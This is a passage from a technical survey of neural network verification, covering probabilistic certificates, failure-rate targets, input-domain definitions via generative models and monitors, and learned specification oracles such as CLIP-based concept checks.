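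In practice p is estimated from samples, which may be misleading, so the certificate has a small chance of error, such as 0.1%. This chance is unrelated to the share of bad inputs in the ball. If the certificate is right, no attacker who stays within the ball can change the answer. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f. Running many copies also takes time, and Baluta and colleagues note that randomisation in one defence, PixelDP, can make predictions 3 to 42 times slower. Researchers have applied related sampling-based certificates to language models.

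Baluta and colleagues use smoothing to argue that the frequency of counterexamples can matter more than their distance. One network might have its nearest counterexample far from x but give the wrong answer to most inputs in the ball around x, while another has a closer counterexample but very few in total. The second is better to smooth, since smoothing takes a vote over the whole ball.

### Natural variation and attackers

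The argument for tolerating rare failures is strongest when inputs vary by chance. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and will probably be too large to verify even if it has none, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. A measured failure rate helps with that decision, while knowing that a counterexample exists does not, because nearly every such network has one.

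An attacker searches for inputs that fail instead of drawing them at random. Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks coped fairly well with heavy random noise but failed on far smaller changes chosen by an optimiser. A tiny share of bad inputs can also be an enormous number. If each of a digit image's 784 pixels can take two values, a ball contains about 10²³⁶ images, and a tolerance of one in a thousand allows about 10²³³ counterexamples. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

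People can also change the distribution without altering the network. Half of the applicants whom the loan network rejects have savings above 1 and would be approved if they declared savings of exactly 1. Once applicants learn this, the rejection rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the lender's calculation is out of date.

Baluta and colleagues reply that the frequency of counterexamples is still related to how easily an image can be attacked. For each image, they found the largest ball in which PROVERO certified that counterexamples were rare, with a threshold of 0.1%. They compared the ball's size with the smallest change that each of two standard attacks needed. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.75 for one digit-recognition network, but only 0.69 and 0.39 for another. The measure is therefore useful for comparing networks that no verifier can handle. It doesn't guarantee that any particular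 image is safe, because even with a strong correlation across images, some can be much easier to attack than the measure suggests.

Apart from the fairness benchmarks, most of these experiments allowed rare failures but still drew inputs uniformly from the boxes and balls that worst-case verifiers use, which were already easy to work with.

### Tolerable failure rates

Safety engineers have long worked with failure rates. Under civil aviation guidance for large aircraft, catastrophic failures should occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Such targets suit hardware, which breaks at random. For software, aviation standards instead prescribe how carefully to develop and test it. A trained network without added noise is like software in that it always gives the same answer to the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often the inputs it gets wrong come up in use. Baluta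 and colleagues cite proposals that road-safety standards for self-driving cars should set failure rates for perception systems that are low enough to be safe and precise enough to verify against.

Different kinds of evidence count differently towards a target failure rate. A worst-case proof shows that the property never fails within a region, whatever the input distribution, so only inputs outside the region can add to the failures. Splitting the input region gives a bound on the failure rate that can be compared directly with the target, as long as the assumed distribution matches the conditions of use. Sampling also gives a bound, but the safety case has to include the chance that the bound is wrong. A smoothing certificate covers only the ball around one input, so an engineer would still need to know how often inputs get no certificate or a wrong answer. None of these rates covers an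 attacker unless the engineer can say how often attacks will happen and how often they will work.

If a controller makes one decision per second and any wrong decision could be catastrophic, aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours allows about one wrong decision in 3.6 trillion. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 25 trillion independent samples without a failure. For a small network the computing time is manageable. At the speed of Webb and colleagues' plain sampler on the car-collision network, 25 trillion runs would take about five days. But the samples would have to follow the distribution of situations that the controller meets in service, and samples drawn from a simulator test the network only on the simulator's approximation of that distribution.

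## On which inputs should a property hold?

A digit classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels accepts any list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and almost every such list looks like grey static. The valid input domain is the set of inputs that the designers want the network to handle. For images, it is a tiny share of the inputs the network accepts. A property that covers every possible input also covers the valid images, but it is usually false, because training does not make a network behave sensibly on static.

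Ordinary software deals with this by checking its input first. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) point out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that a program normally returns an error for an invalid input, whereas a typical network has no error output and runs much the same computation on every input. For example, a digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe still returns a digit.

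Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network should never receive inputs outside its domain in normal operation, so there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on them. But cameras get dirty and break, and an engineer may want the system to detect this and stop. That requirement also needs a definition of the domain, because the system has to recognise images from a faulty camera as invalid.

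### Counterexamples that look like noise

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 properties on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. One property requires the network to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels an image a sneaker. The properties cover all possible images, not just pictures of clothes. Four attack programs and three verifiers looked for counterexamples. The attack programs' best images looked like random noise. The verifiers' images had larger blocks of similar pixels but still no discernible pattern, and no verifier proved any of the properties.

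Dola and colleagues measured how often test generators, programs that search for inputs on which a network fails, produce invalid inputs. They judged validity with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that learns to compress its training images into a few numbers and rebuild them. A VAE rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so they counted inputs with poor scores as invalid. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, with rates ranging from under 1% for some combinations of tool and network to 100% for the tool DeepConcolic.

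The 42% figure depends on which model checks the tests. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of the tests that the generator DLFuzz produced for three digit classifiers, and under 1% for a fourth. PixelCNN++, a different kind of generative model, rejected all of DLFuzz's tests for all four. For digits, Dola and colleagues also set the threshold at the value that best separated digits from pictures of clothing, which is much easier than separating valid digits from damaged ones.

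### Counterexamples that people agree with

Local robustness avoids most of this noise because a small box around a photograph contains mostly images that look like the photograph. Its invalid counterexamples are instead altered images that resemble the class the network chose.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how common false positives are. They ran α,β-CROWN on three digit networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with about 1,000 images for each network and radius. They had other classifiers label each counterexample, and accepted any label chosen by at least 3 of 9 classifiers for digits or 4 of 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted the counterexample as a false positive if the network's answer was among the accepted labels.

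They report false positive rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. Each figure matches the counts for one network at one radius. Adding up the counts for all the networks gives 5.7% and 3.4%.

They also checked all 695 counterexamples for one digit network at radius 0.03 by hand and counted 79 false positives, or 11.4%. (The paper prints 12.86%, but its figure of 88.63% for genuine counterexamples fits 11.4%.) The other classifiers had caught only 35 of the 79, so they are a poor substitute for a person, which is a problem whenever a learned model judges what an image shows.

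Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property to allow any label that the other classifiers gave to the original image, so the network could answer either 1 or 7 for an image that looked like both. They conclude that verifiers can fail to certify a trustworthy model, but on the network they had checked by hand, the change only raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307 out of 993 images. Nearly nine in ten of the original counterexamples were real mistakes, which is decent evidence that local robustness at this radius measures something people care about.

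### Ranges on physical quantities

A property's domain is easiest to state when each input is a named quantity with a unit. The ACAS Xu properties use ranges of distance, angle and speed, and an engineer can check from flight data or physics whether those ranges are sensible. Even sensible ranges can include combinations of values that never occur.

Suppose the lender requires the loan network to approve everyone whose income and savings add up to at least 1. Over the full box, with both inputs between 0 and 2, this is false, because the applicant at (0, 2) scores 0. Now suppose the lender's records show that savings never exceed twice an applicant's income, and add x2 ≤ 2·x1 to the input condition. The property becomes true:

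- If savings are at most 1, the score is x1 + x2, which is at least 1 by assumption.
- If savings are above 1, the score is x1 − x2 + 2, which is below 1 only when savings exceed income by more than 1. With savings at most twice income, that would take an income above 1 and therefore savings above 2, which is outside the box.

One linear condition removed a region of counterexamples, but monotonicity still fails because the applicants at (1, 1) and (1, 1.5) both satisfy the condition. The proof also depends on the lender's claim about savings, so it would not cover a retired applicant with no income and a large bank balance.

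### Rotation, lighting and camera motion

For images, a formula can sometimes describe how a valid input changes. Take a row of three pixels, 0, 1, 0, which could be a slice through a white stroke on a black background. If the picture slides to the right by a fraction t of a pixel and the software blends neighbouring pixels, the row becomes

0, 1 − t, t

An engineer can put a layer that computes these values in front of the network and verify the combined network, whose only input is t, for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1. A maximum-norm ball around the original row would need a radius of 1 to include the same images, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

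Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, describe this as the standard approach to changes in the image plane, such as rotation, and to smooth lighting changes. Rotation is harder to verify than sliding because the pixel values depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, so a verifier has to bound those functions or split the range of angles into small pieces.

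Describing how an image changes when the camera moves requires information that a single photograph lacks. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones, so a formula for the new image has to include the distance to every visible point. Moving round a parked car also reveals surfaces that the first photograph did not show. Some methods for verifying camera-based controllers assume an exact geometric map from the vehicle's position to the image, but such a map often does not exist for complicated real scenes.

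### A generative model as the input condition

If nobody can write the formula, a model can learn it from examples. Suppose G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent values, into an image. Joining G to the network f gives a new network, and the verifier checks

for every z in a box Z, Q(f(G(z)))

The box of latent values represents a curved set of realistic images. Existing verifiers can handle this query because it has the same form as an ordinary output bound.

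Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) A camera on the right wing takes a picture, and a network estimates from it the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The team built the input condition as follows:

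1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with the aircraft up to 11 metres to either side of the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees off course. The originals were 200 by 360 colour pictures, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), and the controller received them as 8 by 16 greyscale ones.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a second network tries to tell them from the training images. The generator received p, θ and two latent values between −1 and 1. The latent values account for what position and heading leave open, such as where the painted dashes fall in the picture.
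3. They trained a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original design.
4. They joined the copy to the controller. The combined network has 4 inputs instead of 128.
5. They cut the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any state and any latent values in each cell could produce.

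With these steering ranges and a model of how the aircraft moves, they could show that it stays on the runway from a large set of starting positions. The important question for this approach is whether the generator's images accurately represent the camera's.

In the first results, points near the edges of the latent box often produced images with visible artefacts, so the team restricted each latent value to between −0.8 and 0.8. This keeps 64% of the box's area. The restriction may also discard some good images, so the team needed a way to measure how much of the real variation was left.

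### Measuring what the generator covers

A generator that produces unrealistic images can cause false alarms and make a property harder to prove, but those images don't make a proof wrong. If the generator can't produce some real inputs, the proof doesn't cover them, and the verifier's output doesn't show the omission.

The loan network is an example of the second kind. Suppose the lender trains a generator on applicants whose savings equal their income, and it learns G(z) = (z, z) for z between 0 and 2. The combined score is 2z up to z = 1 and stays at 2 after that, so a verifier can prove that the score never falls as applicants get richer. The proof is correct even though the network still has the fault with savings, because no two applicants on the line reveal the fault.

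To look for gaps, the taxiing team computed the distance from each training image o to the closest image that the generator can make for the same position and heading:

d(o) = min over z of ‖o − G(p, θ, z)‖₂

The team measured recall as the share of training images with d(o) below a chosen limit. They used a verifier to find the minimum, so the distance does not depend on the luck of a search. They trained the small copy in two ways. The copy trained as a GAN suffered mode collapse: it produced only pictures of the gaps between the dashes and missed large sections of the dashes themselves. A proof based on that generator would not have covered a camera pointing at a dash. The copy trained directly on the larger generator's output scored much better, so they used it. They also report that cutting the latent box reduced its recall only slightly.

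This check has limits. The images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. They also measured recall on the training images. Images with similar pixels can also produce different steering angles, as adversarial examples show. One could solve that last problem by proving the steering range for every image within a distance r of a generated one, where r is large enough to reach the real images. The team mention combining changes to the generator's inputs with changes to pixels as future work, but this would bring back the 128 pixel inputs that the generator had removed.

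A better test would compare what the controller does with real and generated images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) partly does this for the taxiing task and an emergency-braking task. Using held-out data, it plots the perception network's state estimates from real and generated images against the true state. Agreement between these estimates is closer to what the proof requires than a distance in pixels, although a plot of medians and middle ranges would not show a rare image that causes a large estimation error.

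### Better images, fewer proofs

Toledo and colleagues used the same construction for their clothing classifier, replacing the generator with a VAE's decoder, the half that rebuilds images. Counterexamples now mostly resembled boots, trousers or sandals. The team scored each one by how well a larger VAE could rebuild it, with 1 meaning a perfect copy, and the median rose from under 0.1 to over 0.6. The strongest attack found 71 counterexamples, down from 85. The verifier nnenum also proved properties that no tool could prove before, succeeding in 25 of 100 runs (five for each of 20 properties).

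The decoder in this experiment had only two latent values and 24 hidden units so that the verifiers could process it. Each latent value ranged from −3 to 3, which covers about 99.5% of the values that a VAE of this type would draw at random. That percentage is a share of the model's own output, but nobody measured what share of real clothing pictures lies near the two-dimensional sheet of images in the proof. The counterexamples also tended to score higher than real test images, which suggests that the score rewards typical, smooth images more than real ones. Toledo and colleagues say that a useful proof needs further work to guarantee a faithful model.

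Hanspal and Lomuscio measured the effect of improving the decoder. They checked whether a network that classifies faces by gender keeps the same output as a picture of a face gradually turns into its mirror image. Each query covers a line in latent space between the two pictures, an idea from Mirman and colleagues (2021). The image error in the table is the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely.

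| Decoder in front of the network | Image error | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 218.61 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deeper | 107.42 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 89.62 | 0 | 42 | 58 |

With the decoder that produced the most realistic images, the verifier proved nothing within the time limit of up to 800 seconds per query. An engineer who wants proofs therefore has a reason to choose a less realistic decoder. But if a decoder's images are too blurred to show a feature such as glasses, verification does not cover the network's response to glasses, and readers may wrongly conclude from the result that glasses make no difference.

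Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid the decoder by defining the latent space on top of the network's own early layers, through an extra invertible layer. The verifier starts from this latent space and checks only the remaining layers. On the same network, this method proved between 88 and 99 of the 100 queries. A proof took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds on average, depending on how many layers the verifier had to check. They concede that the network under test helps to define its own test, much as it does with Geng and colleagues' activation patterns. Only 34% of the counterexamples for the face networks fooled the full network when turned back into pictures, although a short search nearby found a valid one in every case.

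They don't claim to have solved the coverage problem, which is that a latent set can leave out variations its designer wanted to include. They measure these omissions by checking how far pictures of intermediate poses fall from the line. Wong and Kolter (2020) had derived conditions under which a ball in the latent space of a well-trained VAE contains enough of the intended variations, but the engineer still has to show that the model is well trained.

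*VeriFlow* (2024) uses a flow model, which converts images to latent values and back without loss, so an engineer can compute the latent values of any new image and check whether they lie in the verified region. Two verifiers finished its test queries within seconds. VNN-COMP also has a benchmark of this general type, dist_shift_2023, which joins a generative model of distorted digits to a digit classifier. Ladner and colleagues list it for 2026.

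Testing with generative models takes less computation than verification. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), it finds more meaningful faults but gives no deterministic guarantee. Verifying a network together with a generator gives such a guarantee, but only for images the generator can produce.

### Operational design domains and monitors

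Engineers of self-driving cars and aircraft describe the valid domain in words, as an operational design domain. This lists the conditions in which a system may operate, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. For the taxiing aircraft, it might be one runway in dry daylight, at 5 metres per second, within 10 metres of the centreline. Regulators and pilots can read and challenge such a list. A verifier cannot use it directly, because "dry daylight" must first be turned into a condition on pixels, which again requires formulas or generative models.

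A run-time monitor checks each input as it arrives and refuses those outside the domain, so nobody has to assume that every input will fall inside it. The simplest monitor compares named quantities with their limits. For example, the lender can send anyone whose savings exceed twice their income to the loan officer, and the proof about the loan network then holds for every decision the network makes alone.

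For images, a monitor can watch the values inside the network instead:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the lowest and highest value that each unit in some layer receives.
2. Prove the property for every combination of values within those ranges, using only the layers from there to the output.
3. In use, refuse any input that produces a value outside the ranges.

Suppose the lender's past applicants gave the first ReLU unit of the loan network values from 1.2 to 3.1, and the second unit values from −0.9 to 0.1. The score is then at least 1.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 1, so the network approves everyone within these ranges. The applicant at (0, 2) gives the second unit a value of 1, which is outside its range, so the monitor refers this applicant to the loan officer. It also refers the applicant at (1, 1.5), whom the network would have approved. This method needs no generator and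 skips the early layers, which are often the largest. But passing the monitor doesn't make an input valid, because an unfamiliar image can produce familiar values inside the network.

Dola and colleagues propose guarding a network with an out-of-distribution detector, a model that estimates how well an input fits the training data. Their variational autoencoder (VAE) wrongly rejected 0.3% of digit images and wrongly accepted 1.42% of clothing pictures. When photographs of house numbers were the valid inputs and photographs of animals and vehicles were the invalid ones, it wrongly rejected 2.4% and wrongly accepted 6.19%. They chose these data sets partly because detectors work on them. A VAE trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 can give house numbers a higher score than its own training images, and a detector built on it would accept them.

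Every monitor has to trade off rejecting images that the guarantee covers against accepting images that it doesn't, and both errors matter to the safety of the machine. An aircraft that stops whenever a shadow crosses the runway is hard to use, and one whose monitor accepts too much loses the guarantee. No check of the image alone can catch every failure. If the runway has been repainted with the centreline in the wrong place, the picture can look normal, and the generator would have drawn the same picture for a different position of the aircraft.

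## Can a second learned model supply the missing definition?

A self-driving car should brake when a stop sign is in view. Nobody can write "a stop sign is in view" as a condition on pixels, but engineers can train a network to recognise stop signs and write a specification that refers to that network. A learned model used this way is a specification oracle. It determines which inputs the requirement applies to, whereas a generative model supplies the inputs for a check.

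### A network inside the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how to verify such a requirement. Suppose f is a driving network that turns a camera image into "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and g is a second network that answers "yes" if it recognises a stop sign. The requirement becomes:

for every image x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

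A counterexample is an image that makes g answer "yes" and f choose any other command. The verifier looks for one by giving both networks the same unknown image, much as it handles two copies of one network in a monotonicity query. The solver treats the two networks as one large set of constraints, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool on Marabou without substantially changing its core.

Suppose the lender trains a second network on the decisions of experienced loan officers, and it classifies applicants as creditworthy when x1 + x2/2 ≥ 1.5. The lender then requires the loan network to approve everyone the second network classifies as creditworthy. The applicant at (0.75, 2) is a counterexample, because the second network's score is 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 but the loan network's score is only 2.75 − 2 = 0.75. The lender can therefore find the loan network's fault with savings without writing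 a rule about savings.

Xie and colleagues used the stop sign only as an illustration. Their experiments tested three simpler properties on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with five sets of trained networks for each task.

| Property | What g does | Tasks per data set | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, f answers c | Recognises one class | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout | All proved |
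| If the image resembles the training data and f answers c, f is confident | Rebuilds the image; a large error marks it as unfamiliar | 1,000 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g give nearly the same outputs | Does the same task as f | 50 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The tool therefore produced proofs in 50 of 2,200 tasks. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, and they think the traffic-sign networks passed because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. Another possible explanation is that g never outputs "yes", which would make the first property hold whatever f does. The traffic-sign recognisers had only 15 hidden units each, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy.

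The second property did improve the counterexamples. Without g, the ones Marabou found looked like random noise. With g in the specification, the ones shown in the paper look like digits. Toledo and colleagues found a similar effect when they put a decoder in front of a network.

### If g misses 2% of stop signs

Suppose an engineer has proved the stop-sign property, and g misses 2% of real stop signs. Out of 100,000 pictures of signs, g recognises 98,000, and f certainly brakes for all of those. The proof is silent on the other 2,000. In general,

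Pr(f doesn't brake | a sign is in view) ≤ Pr(g answers "no" | a sign is in view)

This inequality is useful because it carries over to new conditions. If g misses 5% of signs in snow, f misses at most 5% of them too. But the engineer needs labelled pictures of stop signs to measure g's miss rate, and could run f on the same pictures. The proof helps most when g has been tested far more than f.

False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose one camera frame in 1,000 contains a stop sign, and g wrongly outputs "yes" on 0.1% of the rest. In a million frames, g detects 980 of the 1,000 signs and also gives 999 false alarms. The property requires f to brake for all 1,979, so about half the required braking is unnecessary.

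The oracle can also misclassify images inside the region that the verifier searches. Suppose the engineer checks the property in a norm ball around a photograph of a stop sign. If g outputs "no" for an altered image in the ball, the requirement doesn't apply to that image, and f can fail to brake without violating the property. The engineer could close this gap by proving that g outputs "yes" throughout the ball, but the property then reduces to f braking throughout the ball, which is ordinary local robustness and doesn't need g. An oracle is therefore useful mainly for images far from any labelled example, where nobody has checked its outputs.

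### Comparing images with words

Training a separate recogniser for every concept takes labelled images of each one. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on a very large collection of images and their captions, offers a shortcut. One part of CLIP, the image encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part, the text encoder, turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

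cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP to state properties of an image classifier in words. Their basic statement compares two concepts in one image. For example, "wheels > ears" means that the image's vector is closer to the vector for wheels than to the one for ears. They get the vector for a concept by averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". A specification then looks like this:

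if f answers "truck", then wheels > ears

This doesn't define a truck. It requires that when the network answers "truck", it does so on an image with truck-like features.

Checking the specification directly would mean putting CLIP's large image encoder into the verifier along with f. Mangal and colleagues avoided this by using the classifier's own internal description of the image. Their classifier, a ResNet18, turns an image into 512 numbers w, and a final linear layer turns those into class scores. They fitted a linear map, z = Mw + d, that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from w. With q₁ as the vector for wheels and q₂ as the vector for ears, the comparison is

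(z · q₁) / (‖z‖ ‖q₁‖) > (z · q₂) / (‖z‖ ‖q₂‖)

The length of z appears on both sides and cancels. The concept vectors are fixed, so the remaining condition is linear in z, and therefore in w. For example, with two-number vectors, if wheels is (1, 0) and ears is (0.6, 0.8), the condition is z₁ > 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, or z₁ > 2z₂. The condition that "truck" has the highest score is also linear in w, so a standard solver can search for a counterexample. Each search took at most a few seconds.

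The data set, RIVAL10, has ten classes and labels for 18 visual attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one for each class gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. They tried to prove only the comparisons that held on over 95% of the training images.

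To get a region to search, they ran the images that the network classifies as trucks through its early layers and recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers. These ranges define a box, in which they measured how badly each property could fail. "Rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, and "wheels > coloured eyes" had a larger one. Splitting the truck images into 11 groups with separate, smaller boxes reduced the violations. But the boxes in which every property held contained only one point each, so those proofs covered no more than testing those points would. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, as with local robustness. They attribute many of the failures to noise in the boxes, which can contain combinations of values that no real image produces.

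### How reliable is the oracle?

Mangal and colleagues call their method "sound only with respect to the interpretation" that the vision-language model gives to each concept. They checked this interpretation on test images, and the expected comparisons held consistently for trucks, except those involving the concept "text". The map between the two models fits less well, explaining about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, and the paper shows two images on which it goes wrong. In one, ResNet18 mistakes a plane for a ship. CLIP classifies the image correctly when it processes it directly, but classifies it as a ship when given the mapped version of ResNet18's vector. In the other, both ResNet18 and the mapped version mistake a ship for a frog. These examples show how an oracle that reads the image through f can inherit f's mistakes, though not how often this happens.

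CLIP also has its own faults. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. The study compared images of a class that show a typical part, such as a bird's beak, with images of the same class that don't show it and with images of a different class.

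| Images | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Different class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| Everyday objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often a group of images without the part got a higher average score than a group with it. Chance would give 50%. CLIP's scores separate the classes well but barely depend on whether the part is there. This is a problem for "if f answers 'truck', then wheels > ears", since CLIP may score wheels highly on any picture of a truck, even when they are hidden. The property would then mostly check that the two models agree on which images show trucks. The experiment compares one concept across images, whereas Mangal and colleagues compare two concepts in the same image, so the error rates don't transfer directly.

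Later work has mostly moved away from proofs over regions. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to locate faults on test images and to detect likely misclassifications while the system is running.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of concepts that decide a classifier's answer. The method erases concepts from the classifier's internal numbers and checks whether the answer changes. One type of set is enough to preserve the answer when all other concepts are erased, and the other type changes the answer when it is erased. For some ship images, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the answer "ship", which is a problem if the network is supposed to rely on the ship itself.

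With 18 concepts, checking that a set is sufficient could mean trying up to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the answer away from the original. They support this monotonicity assumption with experiments but don't prove it. CLIP is also known to place image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of their shared space, which they correct for by subtracting the average from each kind. This separation affects a comparison like "wheels > ears" less, because anything the two text vectors have in common cancels.

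### From a sentence to a query

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, use learned models to write the query and leave the verifier unchanged. One of their examples is "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." Their program handles it in stages:

1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the beak in a particular photograph.
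3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the program returns "unknown".
4. The program writes a query that lets only the pixels in the box change, and sends it to an ordinary verifier.

The team judged the results by hand. On bird photographs and a table of credit applicants, two language models identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of cases and the operation in 95% to 100%. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder, and the four detector settings were each right in only 23% to 55% of cases. At least one setting was right in 83% of cases, but someone has to know which one. The paper's claim of high fidelity to user intent is fair for the language step and for tables, where each attribute has its own column. For photographs, the approval step is essential. Without it, the verifier would prove a true statement about the wrong pixels in nearly half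 the cases, even at the best setting.

The user asked for the bird to be "classified correctly", but the translated query requires only that the answer stay the same as on the original photograph. The bird classifier is right about 75% of the time, so for about a quarter of photographs the query would require a wrong answer to stay the same. The language model also has to choose from nine operations, such as removing an object, adding noise or raising the contrast. A sentence about beaks therefore becomes a query about local robustness around one photograph, with changes confined to part of the image. This is easier for a user to request and more relevant than robustness to changes in every pixel, but it still does not capture the stop-sign requirement.

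### People as the reference

Huang and colleagues justified local robustness by assuming that people would give the same label to every image in a small region. Hu, Salay and colleagues (*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, 2022) measured how much change people can tolerate. They applied eight kinds of damage to photographs, including frost, blur and noise, and asked roughly 2,000 people whether each picture contained a car. Five people judged each picture after seeing it for 0.2 seconds.

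They put all eight kinds of damage on one scale, from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for a complete loss of visual information. An existing formula for image quality supplies the number. Then they found the point on the scale at which people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to 0.84. This gives two requirements for a network:

- *Correctness preservation*: within the range that people tolerate, the network must be at least as accurate on damaged images as on the originals.
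- *Prediction preservation*: within a similar range, the network must keep its answers as often as it does on images with almost no damage. This needs no labels.

The ranges come from evidence about people and are far wider than the tiny boxes that verifiers handle. They are also specific to the task and the images. On CIFAR-10's smaller, blurrier pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61. Hu and colleagues check networks by sampling damaged images, so the result is a statistical estimate, not a proof. The image-quality formula is also far from the linear conditions that most verifiers accept.

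None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Failing is less serious than it sounds, because the test is very strict. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise, and the standard deviation of the estimated drop was 0.61 percentage points. To pass, its estimated accuracy would have had to be about one point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible because its clean accuracy was already within half a point of 100%. The size of the drop is more informative than whether a network passes. Under changes in contrast, one CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.36% to 91.33% on images that people could still recognise.

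### Who checks the checker?

If nobody can define a stop sign for f, nobody can define one for g, which is also a network. Using a third network to check g raises the same question, and no chain of networks ends in a definition. Whether this makes the proof worthless depends on what g adds.

Xie and colleagues recommend training the oracle g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so that the two make different mistakes. Suppose f misses 1% of stop signs, g misses 2%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100,000 pictures of signs, f misses 1,000. Of these, g recognises 980, each of which is a counterexample that a verifier could find, and the other 20 stay hidden. If instead g misses every sign that f misses, all 1,000 stay hidden and the proof succeeds. The lender would have the same problem if it trained its oracle on the loan network's own decisions. If that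 oracle answered "creditworthy" whenever s ≥ 1.5, every applicant it accepted would also pass the loan network's threshold of 1, and the fault with savings would go undetected.

Independent errors therefore help in finding faults, but they can't be what makes a proof convincing. A successful proof means that g misses every sign that f misses, so their errors are as dependent as possible. Training the two models on different data doesn't guarantee independent errors. Szegedy and colleagues found that some images altered to fool one network also fooled another trained on different examples. Afzal and colleagues' panel of other classifiers missed more than half of the false positives that a person caught.

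A stronger reply is that g can be easier to trust than f. It answers one yes-or-no question, and many companies could use the same g. Xie and colleagues suggest public collections of specification networks, or reference networks from regulators and certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV. If g recognized about 69,000 independent pictures of stop signs without a miss, that would show with 99.9% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. An auditor would do this test once, and a proof could then extend the limit to each new version of f. Testing every version of f on the same pictures would be simpler, but developers who see the results can end up tuning f to those pictures. The practical obstacle is size, since the networks in these experiments had at most about a hundred hidden units. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), for example,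 addresses this obstacle for related systems by using approximate bounds to check networks that feed into a logical reasoner.

The most modest reply is that some assurance is better than none, and the counterexamples may be more useful than the proofs. If f and g disagree about a realistic picture of a road, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can look at the picture and say which. The person doesn't need a definition of a stop sign to do this, so the regress stops, but only for pictures on which the two networks disagree.

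## Can a network's required properties be derived from the safety of the whole system?

Engineers can define a collision exactly, even if they cannot define "obstacle" in pixels. "The car must not hit anything" is a system-level safety requirement, one that applies to the whole car. If engineers also know how the car moves, they can work backwards from this requirement to what the network has to get right.

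### From stopping distance to an error bound

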